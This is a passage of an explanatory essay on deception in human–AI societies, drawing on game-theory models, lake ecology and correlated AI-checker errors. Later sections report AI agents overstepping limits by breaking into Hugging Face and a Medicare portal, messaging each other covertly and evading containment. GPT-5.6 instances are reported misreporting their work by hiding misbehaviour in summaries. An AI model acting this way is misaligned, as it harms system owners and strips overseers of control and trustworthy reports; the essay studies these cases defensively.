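The outcome depended heavily on how many points agents lost by deceiving. Agents could not keep spreading confusion if they lost more than about 0.2 points per game by doing so, whereas planting false memories remained viable up to a loss of about 0.9. When deceivers lost nothing, cooperation collapsed completely, after about 2,600 generations of confusion or 500 of false memories. Kopp and colleagues suggest making deception harder to sustain through penalties, or by teaching people to resist it so that deceivers have to put in more effort.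 AI agents are likely to make deception easier to sustain.

The model probably exaggerates how far the damage spreads. Its agents can't recognise or punish deception. They also can't tell their partners apart, so they will take revenge on an innocent partner for what somebody else did, or seems to have done. Real people can avoid a particular liar and go on trusting their friends. But people who deal with anonymous accounts online may be more like these agents than like villagers who know each other.

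In *Self-governing hybrid societies and deception*, Sarkadi (2024) examined large-scale deceptive attacks on societies of people and machines with a limited ability to adapt. According to Song and colleagues' summary, cooperation recovers if members allow for the possibility of deception when deciding how far to trust strangers. This takes mental effort because people must partly give up their habit of believing what they are told, but they can still rely on those they have dealt with before.

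### The race to outthink each other

Deceivers and investigators in these models have fixed abilities, but real ones learn to anticipate each other. Psychologists call the ability to reason about what others believe and want "theory of mind", and it comes in levels. Suppose a fraudster forges an invoice. A clerk who considers what a fraudster would want will check invoices against delivery notes. A fraudster who anticipates this check will forge the delivery note too, and the clerk then has to anticipate the second forgery.

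*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), also by Sarkadi, modelled competition between deceivers and investigators with different levels of theory of mind. Investigators had to be one level above the deceivers to dominate them. Each side's improvement gave the other a reason to improve, which produced another cycle. So a checking system that works today can stop working just because deceivers have learned to think one step further.

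Investigators who can't keep up with deceivers can still protect themselves by partly ignoring what they see. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated agents learned to mislead others by acting in ways that hid what they wanted, and the agents watching them used this defence. It limits what a cleverer deceiver can achieve, but it also throws away honest information.

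Thinking too many steps ahead can also hurt an agent. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy* found that overly cautious agents suspected straightforward partners of trickery and lost out as a result. Sarkadi and colleagues describe a related problem from earlier simulations, in which an interrogator can be so sceptical that it draws a false conclusion from a true message sent by a speaker who had decided not to deceive. An AI system that screens for deception could make the same mistake if its developer trained it only against clever liars.

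### How far the assumptions hold

None of these models represents a particular society, and their numbers aren't forecasts. The models are most useful for finding mechanisms that are easy to miss, such as honest agents making deception more profitable. A mechanism should be taken more seriously if it still appears under more realistic assumptions.

Every model described here keeps payoffs fixed, although AI is changing them. In the Deceiver's Game, suppose AI gradually reduces the cost of deceiving, *θ*, from 0.4 to 0.26 while the cost of checking stays at 0.25. The share of deceivers at the balance point remains 50%, but truth-tellers fall from 30% to 2% and investigators rise from 20% to 48%. If *θ* then drops below 0.25, deceivers do better than both other groups and take over. A society that monitored only the amount of deception would get no warning. If the cost of checking fell by as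 much as the cost of deceiving, the share of deceivers would shrink instead, so the outcome depends on whether AI reduces both costs equally quickly.

Iñiguez and colleagues note that many evolutionary models find a stable mix of honesty and deception, but that the proportions generally depend on the exact payoffs. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (2019) calculated separate shares of liars and believers for four types of lie, whereas Sarkadi and colleagues and Song and colleagues treat all deception as one strategy. A single percentage of deceivers could not show, for example, that a society had many white lies but very little fraud.

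Deception may also benefit deceivers less than the models assume. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, AI agents playing a party game with impostors mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies. They did this more under social pressure, but it rarely improved their chances of winning. If that were typical, deception would harm deceivers more than it helped them and would die out by itself. But deceiving is unusually hard in a game where everyone knows there are impostors. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* argues the opposite for ordinary life, where people reward those who seem cooperative, so there is more to gain by faking cooperation in a more cooperative society.

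Song and colleagues cite earlier work on the Deceiver's Game in which deception became a stable strategy only when agents wanted to do better than others, not when they cared only about their own payoff. They add that deceivers willing to harm themselves in order to harm others are probably impossible to deter. For example, a fine may stop a fraudster who wants money, but not a hostile state that counts its victim's losses as a gain.

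In these population models, members copy whoever earns most, which is a crude account of how people behave. Many people wouldn't commit fraud even if they saw neighbours get rich from it, and laws and professional standards limit what they can copy. AI agents may fit the assumption better in one respect, because companies tend to keep the agents that perform well and drop the others. But strategies in the population models spread from one member to the next, which gives investigators time to respond, while agents that run on the same AI model can all change at once when the developer updates it.

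Song and colleagues also assume that investigations never fail, but people and the AI detectors tested so far often miss deception. If investigators miss some deceptions, their advantage over deceivers shrinks and the balance point moves towards more deception, much as it does with the faulty exposure term.

Nobody has yet fitted these models to a real population. Sarkadi and colleagues propose using data on how often people lie to one another, which show that a few people tell most of the lies. Their model would have to change to reproduce that pattern, because it gives every deceiver the same skill and makes every agent either a deceiver or not. Laboratory experiments could test the models more directly. Researchers could let volunteers choose among the three strategies in the Deceiver's Game for real money, change the price of a check, and count how many choose each strategy. The Deceiver's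 Game predicts that halving the price will leave about as many people checking as before, while many more tell the truth.

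## Tipping points, diversity and separation: what ecology contributes

The quick and sturdy societies described earlier each had a fixed threshold below which honesty disappears. In nature, slow pressure such as pollution can move a threshold, so an ecosystem may look healthy for years while the shock needed to ruin it gets smaller. Ecologists have studied how this happens and whether anyone can detect it in advance. They have also studied how diversity and separation protect ecosystems, and how animals survive alongside others that deceive them.

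### A threshold that moves

Suppose steady pressure from deceptive AI agents raises the sturdy society's threshold, for example by making honest members harder to recognise. If *p* is the pressure, from 0 to 1, let the threshold be

*a* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*

Like the original equation, this is only an illustration.

| Pressure, *p* | Threshold, *a* | Largest fall in honesty the society can survive | Time to halve a small outbreak of dishonesty |
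|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | just under 70 points | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | just under 50 points | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | just under 30 points | 4.6 |

If everyone is honest to begin with, everyone stays honest as the pressure rises, so a survey would show no problem until a shock arrives. After a shock that leaves half the members honest, the society recovers if *p* is below 0.4 and loses its honesty if it is above 0.4. People would probably blame the shock, even if the society had recovered from an identical one ten years earlier.

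Removing the pressure after a collapse doesn't reverse the collapse. Suppose only 10% of members are still honest when the government shuts down every deceptive agent. The threshold drops back to 30%, but the honest share is still below it and keeps declining. Something else has to raise that share above 30% before it can grow by itself.

Acting early avoids this problem. If *p* is 0.6 when a shock halves the number of honest members, their share takes about nine units of time to fall from 50% to 30%. If the units are months, the government has about nine months in which removing the pressure is enough.

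### Costly return in shallow lakes

The shallow lake is the best-known ecosystem that seems to work like this. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes two states, each of which maintains itself. In a clear lake, underwater plants hold down the sediment, take up nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. In a murky lake, algae and mud block the light that plants need, while waves and feeding fish keep stirring up the bare mud.

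Phosphorus from sewage and farm run-off feeds the algae in lakes. In a computer model from *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes*, a clear lake turned murky when it received more than 3.7 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day, but a murky lake cleared only when the supply fell below 1.3. A manager who acted just after the lake turned murky would have to cut the supply by nearly two-thirds to clear it, even though the last increase that triggered the change was small.

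Between those two values, either state can last, and a single shock can switch the lake from one to the other. *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* warns that cutting the water plants could be such a shock. Boaters may see the plants as just a nuisance, as office staff may see the requirement for a second signature. Managers can also use a shock to restore a lake. Removing most of the fish sometimes clears the water long enough for the plants to return.

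The gap between the point of collapse and the point of return depends on how strongly each state reinforces itself. *Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis* reports an experiment in which stronger feedback made the apparent gap larger. In the honesty model, the feedback arises because honesty benefits people only if enough others are honest. Laws that protect honest people regardless of what others do would weaken this feedback and might make a collapse easier to reverse.

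Ecologists disagree about how many lakes have two states. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues analysed 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States (*Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, 2023). When they averaged several years of data, the lakes fell closer to a single line, whereas two states should have sorted them more clearly into two groups. Among the 99 lakes with enough data, phosphorus explained 70% of the variation in algae in a single year and 83% in five-year averages. Murkiness mostly followed pollution, and there was no sign that lakes collapsed at one pollution level and recovered at a different one.

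Some individual lakes may still have a threshold. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) studied nine lakes in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* and found four with a shift that fitted the theory, though in each lake only one of the two plankton groups they examined showed it.

Nobody knows which pattern honesty follows. If it behaves like most of the lakes that Davidson and colleagues analysed, it will recover roughly in proportion to the drop in pressure, and a late response will still work. If it has a threshold, a late response may achieve nothing. It therefore makes sense to allow for a possible threshold when acting early takes few resources, but the lake evidence is too weak to justify drastic measures.

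The speed of change may matter as well as its size. According to *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems*, a modelling study, rapid change can cause a collapse before conditions reach the usual tipping point. Laws and habits also adapt slowly, so a level of deception that a society could get used to over 20 years might overwhelm it if it arrived in two years.

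### Warning signs and false alarms

In 2009, Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in *Nature* that many systems show early-warning signals as they approach a tipping point. The systems take longer to recover from small disturbances, which ecologists call critical slowing down. New disturbances then arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded, so measurements vary more and each resembles the last more closely.

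The honesty model behaves this way. As *p* rises from 0 to 0.8, a small outbreak of dishonesty takes 2.3 times as long to halve. If small outbreaks occur at random, the variance of the honest share also becomes 2.3 times as large. These signals show that a smaller shock would now be enough to tip the system, but they can't predict when a large shock will come.

The signals can also be misleading. Suppose faster communication doubles *k*, the pace at which people copy one another, from 0.5 to 1, while deception raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6. The sturdy society then becomes the quick one. It recovers slightly faster from small shocks, which looks like an improvement, but it can no longer survive a large one.

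Early-warning signals have worked in at least one large experiment. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes how Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish in a Wisconsin lake until its food web shifted. Before the shift, both the variance of the measurements and the similarity between successive ones rose. However, the researchers knew what to look for, because they were causing the shift themselves.

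Ordinary monitoring is a harder test. O'Brien and colleagues applied the main methods to 286 series of plankton measurements, of which 44 led up to a shift that fitted the theory. Most indicators did no better than chance. The best method, which combined several measurements, was right about 71% of the time with yearly data and 59% with monthly data, though both figures were very uncertain.

One machine-learning model detected 92% of the approaching shifts in monthly data from lakes, but it also gave false alarms on 80% of the series with no approaching shift. If it monitored 100 societies with the same accuracy, and 10 of them were heading for a collapse, it would raise about 9 correct alarms and 72 false ones. An alarm would therefore increase a society's estimated chance of collapse only from 10% to 11%. A version trained on rescaled data detected 12% of the shifts and gave false alarms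 on 23% of the other series, so an alarm from it would lower the estimate to about 5%. The researchers did not tune the model to each lake, which might have improved its accuracy.

The theory also has gaps. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) point out in *Early warning signals* that some systems shift abruptly without slowing down first, while others slow down without shifting. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reported a negative result for honey bee colony collapse.

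A few researchers have looked for these signals in online activity, including in a 2012 paper on blog posts and in *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity* (2013). But a burst of posting is very different from a loss of trust, and there seems to be no published test in which the signals predicted a collapse of trust or honesty. Such predictions may be difficult because, according to *Network resilience* (2020), the same signal can precede either collapse or preservation when people are part of the system, and their reactions can partly mute it. Deceivers could also interfere with the measurements. If officials estimated trust from online posts, a swarm of AI agents could keep the figures steady until it was ready to attack.

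### Different responses to the same trick

Ecosystems are often more resilient if several species do the same job but respond differently to disturbances, which ecologists call response diversity. On Jamaica's coral reefs, fish and sea urchins both used to eat the seaweed that competes with coral. After people had overfished the reefs, the urchins, which were abundant, did most of the grazing. In the early 1980s, a disease killed nearly all of them, and seaweed spread. Terence Hughes reported in 1994 that coral cover had fallen from over 50% in the late 1970s to under 5% by the early 1990s, partly because of hurricanes.

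Groups of AI checkers can have the same weakness. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of deceptions. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1% (0.1³). But suppose 5% of deceptions exploit a common blind spot that fools every checker, and each checker still misses 10% overall. Each then misses about 5.3% of the remaining deceptions, and the share that gets past all three is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5%

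This is 50 times as many as with independent checkers, although testing each checker separately would give the same results in both cases. Adding ten more checkers with the same blind spot wouldn't help, but adding even one poor checker without it would. If this fourth checker misses 30% of all deceptions, only 1.5% get past all four.

In this example, the correlation between any two checkers' errors is 0.47. Researchers have found similar correlations in current language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

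Larger panels do not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The panel was equivalent to only about two independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been below one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

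More capable models may share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% by chance. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

People's errors seem to be less alike than AI models' errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The study did not detect the models' biases spreading to people on the forecasting site Metaculus, but its test would probably have missed a small effect.

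Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such correlations can be misleading, because models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When they allowed for difficulty, most of the apparent excess correlation disappeared, and some turned negative. However, they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot that all the models shared would look like a hard question. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each item, and found that difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset.

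If a deception fools all three of an organisation's AI checkers, it gets through whatever the reason, but the right remedy depends on why they failed. If the models share a blind spot, adding a person or a very different kind of checker should help. If the deception is hard for any person or model to detect, the organisation needs better evidence, for example by calling the supplier.

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary mistakes, whereas a deceiver would look for mistakes that models share. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) comes closer to testing deliberate deception. It tested seven models on false claims supported by fabricated evidence, and their accuracy fell by 44% to 83% in the hardest version. All seven were vulnerable to the same method, though this doesn't prove that the same fabrications fooled them all.

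Diversity can also reduce accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. However, the mixed panel was less accurate than the three leading models from different companies on one dataset (91.5% correct against 93.3%), though more accurate on another (71.3% against 68.0%).

An organisation that wants the best results on an ordinary day may therefore choose the same leading models as everyone else. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 argument by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that a shared decision rule can look best to each user and still make society worse off, because everyone's failures coincide. An organisation that uses a less accurate checker for the sake of diversity accepts the loss of accuracy itself, but much of the benefit goes to others. A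 regulator might have to require diversity in banking or elections, where simultaneous failures would do the most damage.

### Walls that stop help as well as harm

Separating a system into modules, with many links inside each and few between them, can contain damage. Luis Gilarranz and colleagues tested this in 2017 with springtails, tiny soil animals, in a network of linked habitats. When they disturbed one population, the harm mostly stayed within its module. But in their computer model of the same network, separation reduced the total population when there was no disturbance.

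The honesty model shows a similar trade-off. Suppose a society of 1,000 has a threshold of 60%, and its members either all mix or live in ten separate communities of 100. A shock turns some members dishonest. If the communities are separate, it affects everyone in one community before reaching the next.

| | Honest members in the end if everyone mixes | Honest members in the end in separate communities |
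|---|---|---|
| 300 members turn dishonest | 1,000 | 700 |
| 500 members turn dishonest | 0 | 500 |

Separation saves half the society from the larger shock, but after the smaller one it leaves three communities without honest neighbours who could have helped them recover. It also does not protect against a deceiver who can reach every community at once. If half the members of every community turn dishonest, all ten communities collapse. Swarms of AI agents could attack this way, since they can easily plant the same story in many communities. People in separate communities may also take longer to notice that they have all heard the same story.

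*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating AI agents that trade with one another. The agents would work in controlled markets with gates to the outside world. Barriers inside a market would stop an agent that runs code from contacting one that handles data, except through a slow, monitored gateway. "Circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading after unusual activity, such as a sudden jump in transactions.

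Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a basic difficulty with this proposal. The agents are useful because they affect the outside world, but every channel that lets them do so could also let harm out. People reviewing what passes through these channels might be overwhelmed or manipulated. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that the right amount of separation may differ by sector, with a sealed testing environment for high-risk uses. If nobody builds barriers, AI agents will take part in the existing economy.

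Barriers also delay corrections. If a gateway holds every message for a day, a warning about a false supplier will arrive a day late. Letting warnings through faster would help, but deceivers would then disguise their messages as warnings. The rule for employees who suspect a payment could also work at a gateway. Any warning could briefly pause one transaction, but any further action would need the usual checks.

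### Holling's cycle of growth and collapse

Holling also proposed that ecosystems tend to go through an "adaptive cycle" of four phases. Fast-growing plants first colonise open ground. As the forest matures, large trees take up most of the light and nutrients, and the forest becomes more tightly connected and less flexible. A fire or insect outbreak then destroys much of it and releases the nutrients. In the last phase, new combinations of species establish themselves, and growth begins again.

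Defences against deception might follow a similar pattern. Suppose banks try many ways of identifying customers, and one of them, such as voice recognition, becomes the standard. Staff forget the alternatives. When AI agents learn to clone voices, the standard fails everywhere, and banks start experimenting again. If this pattern holds, relying on a defence is most dangerous when everyone uses it, and keeping a few older methods in use would make its failure less severe.

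Critics object that the cycle fits almost any history. Its supporters accept that systems can skip phases or go through them out of order, and some have called it a metaphor. But if every order is possible, the cycle predicts very little. Social scientists also object that resilience thinking borrowed from ecology pays too little attention to power and culture, as Muriel Cote and Andrea Nightingale argued in 2012. When a bank's security fails, for example, managers decide who bears the losses, whereas a forest fire involves no such decision.

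Researchers could still test one part of the idea by examining whether industries that rely on a single method of checking identity suffer fewer but larger frauds than industries that use several.

### Mimics and cuckoos

Deception is common in nature, and many species have long lived alongside deceivers. Harmless hoverflies, for instance, have the yellow and black stripes of wasps, so predators that have learned to avoid wasps often leave hoverflies alone too. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry, after Henry Walter Bates, who described it in butterflies in 1862.

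Mimicry becomes less useful as mimics become more common, because predators find that striped insects are usually safe to eat. A predator should start ignoring the stripes when the share of mimics exceeds

*g* / (*g* + *f*)

Here *g* is the harm from ignoring a genuine signal and *f* the harm from believing a fake one. If a sting harms the predator four times as much as a lost meal, *g* is 4 and *f* is 1, so the stripes protect hoverflies until hoverflies make up 80% of striped insects. Beyond that point, predators attack all striped insects, and the wasps that hoverflies mimic lose their protection too.

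The same formula applies to messages that claim to come from a bank. Ignoring a genuine offer of a better savings account costs a customer little, but falling for a fake one could cost her 50 times as much. She should therefore ignore all such offers once more than about 2% are fake. Ignoring a genuine warning that someone is emptying her account could cost as much as falling for a fake warning, so she should respond to such warnings until half of them are fake. This may help explain why fraudsters so often imitate security warnings. Banks should therefore give customers an easy way to verify a warning, so that they don't have to choose between obeying it and ignoring it.

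Brood parasites such as cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. Hosts can throw out an egg that looks wrong, but they risk throwing out one of their own. In 1988, Nick Davies and Michael Brooke reported that reed warblers in England rejected more lookalike eggs after seeing a stuffed cuckoo at the nest. The birds thus became more suspicious when they had a specific reason, and risked fewer of their own eggs than if they had suspected every egg.

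Their defences also weakened as cuckoos became rarer. Brooke, Davies and David Noble placed model eggs unlike the warblers' own in nests at the same site over several years. The share of nests in which warblers rejected these eggs fell from 75% in the mid-1980s to 25% in 1997. This was too fast for genetic evolution, so the birds were probably adjusting their behaviour. Members in the Deceiver's Game similarly stop checking when deceivers become rare.

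Cuckoos and their hosts coexist partly because complete victory would harm the winner. If cuckoos took over every nest, there would soon be no hosts left to raise their chicks. Some human deceivers have a similar reason for restraint. A dishonest seller, for example, needs buyers to keep trusting the online market. A hostile government that uses AI agents to weaken another country doesn't need that country to thrive, so it has no such reason to hold back.

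### Where the comparison with nature breaks down

Ecosystems have no agreed purpose. A murky lake suits algae and counts as damaged only because people prefer clear water. Societies do have purposes, and their members can argue about which matter most. Managers can restore a lake by removing most of its fish, but a government can't treat people that way. Expelling everyone it suspects of deception would harm many honest people and might destroy the trust it was trying to protect.

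Most ecosystems also change more slowly than AI systems. A cuckoo egg that better mimics the host's spreads over generations of birds, while a developer can update millions of copies of an AI agent in a day. The update could give every copy the same new weakness, but it could also repair a known one everywhere at once. A society that uses many different systems has to repair each one separately, which is one disadvantage of diversity, but diversity is most valuable against weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

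Finally, unlike a lake, a society can plan. Its government can set up a reserve, keep alternative checks in use and reduce pressure before a collapse. But deceivers can plan too. An AI agent or the person directing it could wait for a moment of weakness, such as an election or a bank failure, whereas phosphorus enters a lake regardless of the lake's condition.

People also react to predictions. If a government announced that public honesty was close to collapse, some people might stop dealing honestly because they expected others to stop first. A false warning could therefore cause the collapse it predicted, which would give deceivers a reason to spread one.

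## How a society recovers after deception has succeeded

To recover from a successful deception, people have to notice it, contain it, find out what happened, correct the false beliefs, undo the actions those beliefs led to, repair trust and change how they work. These steps overlap. A bank can freeze an account before anyone knows who controls it, and investigators may still be finding victims after the first ones have their money back. But people can't correct a belief they don't know is false, so noticing the deception late delays almost every other step.

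### Noticing and disclosure

People usually discover a deception by comparing what they believe with a source that the deceiver doesn't control, such as a bank statement. Suppose an office compares its payments with its delivery records every 30 days. If the comparison always works, a false payment goes unnoticed for an average of 15 days. If each comparison misses half of the false payments, the average rises to 45 days. Weekly comparisons that also miss half would reduce it to about 10 days. A deceiver who has also forged the delivery records can pass every comparison, however frequent.

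Once somebody has noticed the deception, the people affected have to hear about it. Two incidents in 2026 show how long this can take. Both were mainly cases of unauthorised access, not deception, so they are useful here only for showing how quickly they were discovered and disclosed.

From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company detected the intrusion through its own monitoring but didn't yet know which AI model was behind it. OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's later technical report, a security alert on 19 July led the company to examine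 its agents' activity. The next day, the two companies found that the agents had collected the same credentials that Hugging Face had lost. OpenAI (2026) announced its agents' role on 21 July.

The other incident began on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Most of the later dates in the right-hand column come from government documents released on 23 November and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The documents date the intrusion to the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, which was still 18 June in the United States. Days are counted from the start of each intrusion.

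| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion began | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learned of its agents' role | 20 July (day 9) | by 12 August (day 55) |
| OpenAI told the system's owner | 20 July (day 9) | 10 September (day 84) |
| The owner knew of the intrusion | by 16 July (day 5) | 11 September (day 85) |
| The public learned of the intrusion | 16 July (day 5) | late September |
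| A detailed account appeared | 26 August (day 46) | 23 November (day 158) |

Hugging Face was monitoring its own systems and could warn others within days. In the Australian case, nobody noticed the intrusion at the time. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI found it only when reviewing its agents' past activity, and that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might not have discovered it otherwise.

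At least 29 of the 84 days passed after OpenAI had recorded the incident. OpenAI attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At the hearing, Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform those affected even with partial information. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face supports this. It referred to a "pre-release model", and a week later OpenAI clarified that the model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. The detail was easy to correct, and the imprecise wording had not delayed Hugging Face.

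Early disclosure is riskier when it could warn the deceiver. An office that suspects a supplier is fake may want its bank to freeze the supplier's account before the supplier finds out. This risk justifies telling the bank and other victims privately before making the suspicion public, but it doesn't justify leaving them uninformed.

The message also has to reach someone who will act on it. OpenAI emailed an address the agency running the portal uses for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office heard on 19 September. Faster notification alone might not have solved the problem, because the agency had a record of handling breaches slowly. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports an audit finding that the agency processed only 27% of confirmed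 data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025.

Victims can also have reasons to delay publicity. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the Medicare incident without mutual agreement. A government may need a few days to prepare accurate advice, but it may also want to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason explains a delay.

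Noticing can also fail inside an organisation, when the people who could act on the evidence don't have it or don't understand it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw agents leaving one another unauthorised messages in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert linked unusual network activity to a cybersecurity test, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders who handled a more serious alert on 5 July didn't realise how significant the agents' communication was.

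A deceiver can delay discovery by hiding the evidence. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that during the training of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, several instances wrote instructions into summaries of their work to conceal mistakes or other misbehaviour from the user. Anyone who had relied on such a summary to check the work would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI discovered this behaviour on 9 July and made it public 69 days later, on 16 September.

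### Containing the damage and establishing what happened

Containment means stopping a deception from doing more damage. An office might freeze payments to a suspected supplier, mark its records as unreliable and suspend the AI agent that approved it. Someone must have the authority to do this before all the facts are known, and that authority is easier to grant if the measures are temporary.

Containment can start quickly and still take days to finish, as OpenAI's response shows. In the first hours of 20 July, staff disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used to communicate and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the family of models involved. But it found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

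An attempt at containment earlier that month had been too narrow. On 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised system offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. An office could make the same mistake by blocking a fraudster's email address while the fraudster still controls a supplier's account. The remedy is to contain more at first than the evidence requires, then release what turns out to be safe.

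Working out what happened requires records that the deceiver hasn't altered. After an intrusion, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified which credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity, in hours instead of the usual days. The AI services that Hugging Face tried first had refused to process the log because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to a model with publicly available weights that it could run on its own machines. Organisations that expect to use AI in an investigation should test beforehand whether the system will process that kind of evidence.

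Decoys can obstruct an investigation with little effort from the deceiver. If an AI agent creates 50 false trails for every real one, and an investigator needs 20 minutes to rule out each, the decoys add about 17 hours of work per real trail. AI can speed up sorting the trails, but a deceiver can plant text in the records to mislead the AI system that reads them.

Much of the evidence about a deception is in people's memories, which an AI system can distort. In a 2024 experiment by Samantha Chan and colleagues, 200 people watched a video of a robbery, and some were then asked misleading questions about it. Participants interviewed by a chatbot that reinforced their wrong answers formed over three times as many false memories as those who received no misleading questions. The number hadn't fallen a week later. Investigators should therefore record what witnesses remember before they discuss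 it with an AI assistant or one another.

Investigating incidents afterwards can be very expensive. According to Information Age, OpenAI said in the week before the Australian hearing that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on a review in which its AI models were searching about 50 petabytes of data. It has informed over 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Few companies could afford such a search. OpenAI also held most of the evidence about its agents, so the affected organisations depended on the company responsible. OpenAI let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. A shared requirement to preserve agents' records and give independent investigators access to them would make such scrutiny depend less on a company's goodwill.

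### Correcting what people believe

A retraction doesn't completely erase a false claim. In experiments that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, participants read reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet held paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still used the flammable materials to explain details such as the thick smoke. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

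One explanation is that removing the false claim leaves a gap in the story. Participants relied on the false claim less when the correction offered another cause, such as arson. If an office tells its staff only that "the new bank details were false", some may still believe the supplier has moved banks. It would do better to explain that a fraudster had taken over the supplier's email account and that the supplier never changed banks.

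Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in 2020 and found that false claims had only a small influence, on average, after they were corrected. The influence was larger when the claim had come from a credible source, when people had heard it repeatedly, or when the correction came late. An AI agent that sounds like an expert and repeats its claims could easily create the first two conditions, and slow disclosure creates the third.

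Corrections rarely backfire. In 2021, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood reported experiments on 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. The fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by an average of 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

It is less clear how long the effects of corrections last. John Carey and colleagues found in 2022 that fact-checks about COVID-19 reduced false beliefs in the United States, Britain and Canada, but the effect disappeared in later surveys, even among people who had seen several fact-checks. People probably kept hearing the false claims, as they would from AI agents that keep talking to them. A single correction is then unlikely to be enough, though it can still help someone who has to decide this week whether to make a payment.

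Correcting a false claim may not undo the attitude it produced. In experiments published in 2016, Emily Thorson showed participants a damaging false claim about a political candidate and immediately corrected it. Participants accepted the correction but still thought less of the candidate. A business or an official cleared of a false accusation may therefore need more than a retraction. A survey that measures only whether people still believe the accusation would miss the remaining damage.

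Reaching people who have been deceived is often a bigger problem than persuading them. Suppose a false story has convinced 20,000 people. If a correction reaches 30% of them and persuades half of those, 17,000 still believe the story. If it reaches 95% and again persuades half, 10,500 do. Reaching that many people is hard when a rumour has spread by word of mouth, but an AI agent's operator may have a record of every conversation. The operator could send a correction to exactly the people the agent misled if it had kept the record and was willing to use it, but a hostile operator would do neither.

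Preparing people before they meet a falsehood avoids some of these problems, but only if somebody anticipates the kind of trick involved.

### Dialogues that correct and dialogues that mislead

AI systems may be good at correcting false beliefs, because they can respond to each person's reasons. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in 2024 with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their evidence for it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 to be true and one to be misleading.

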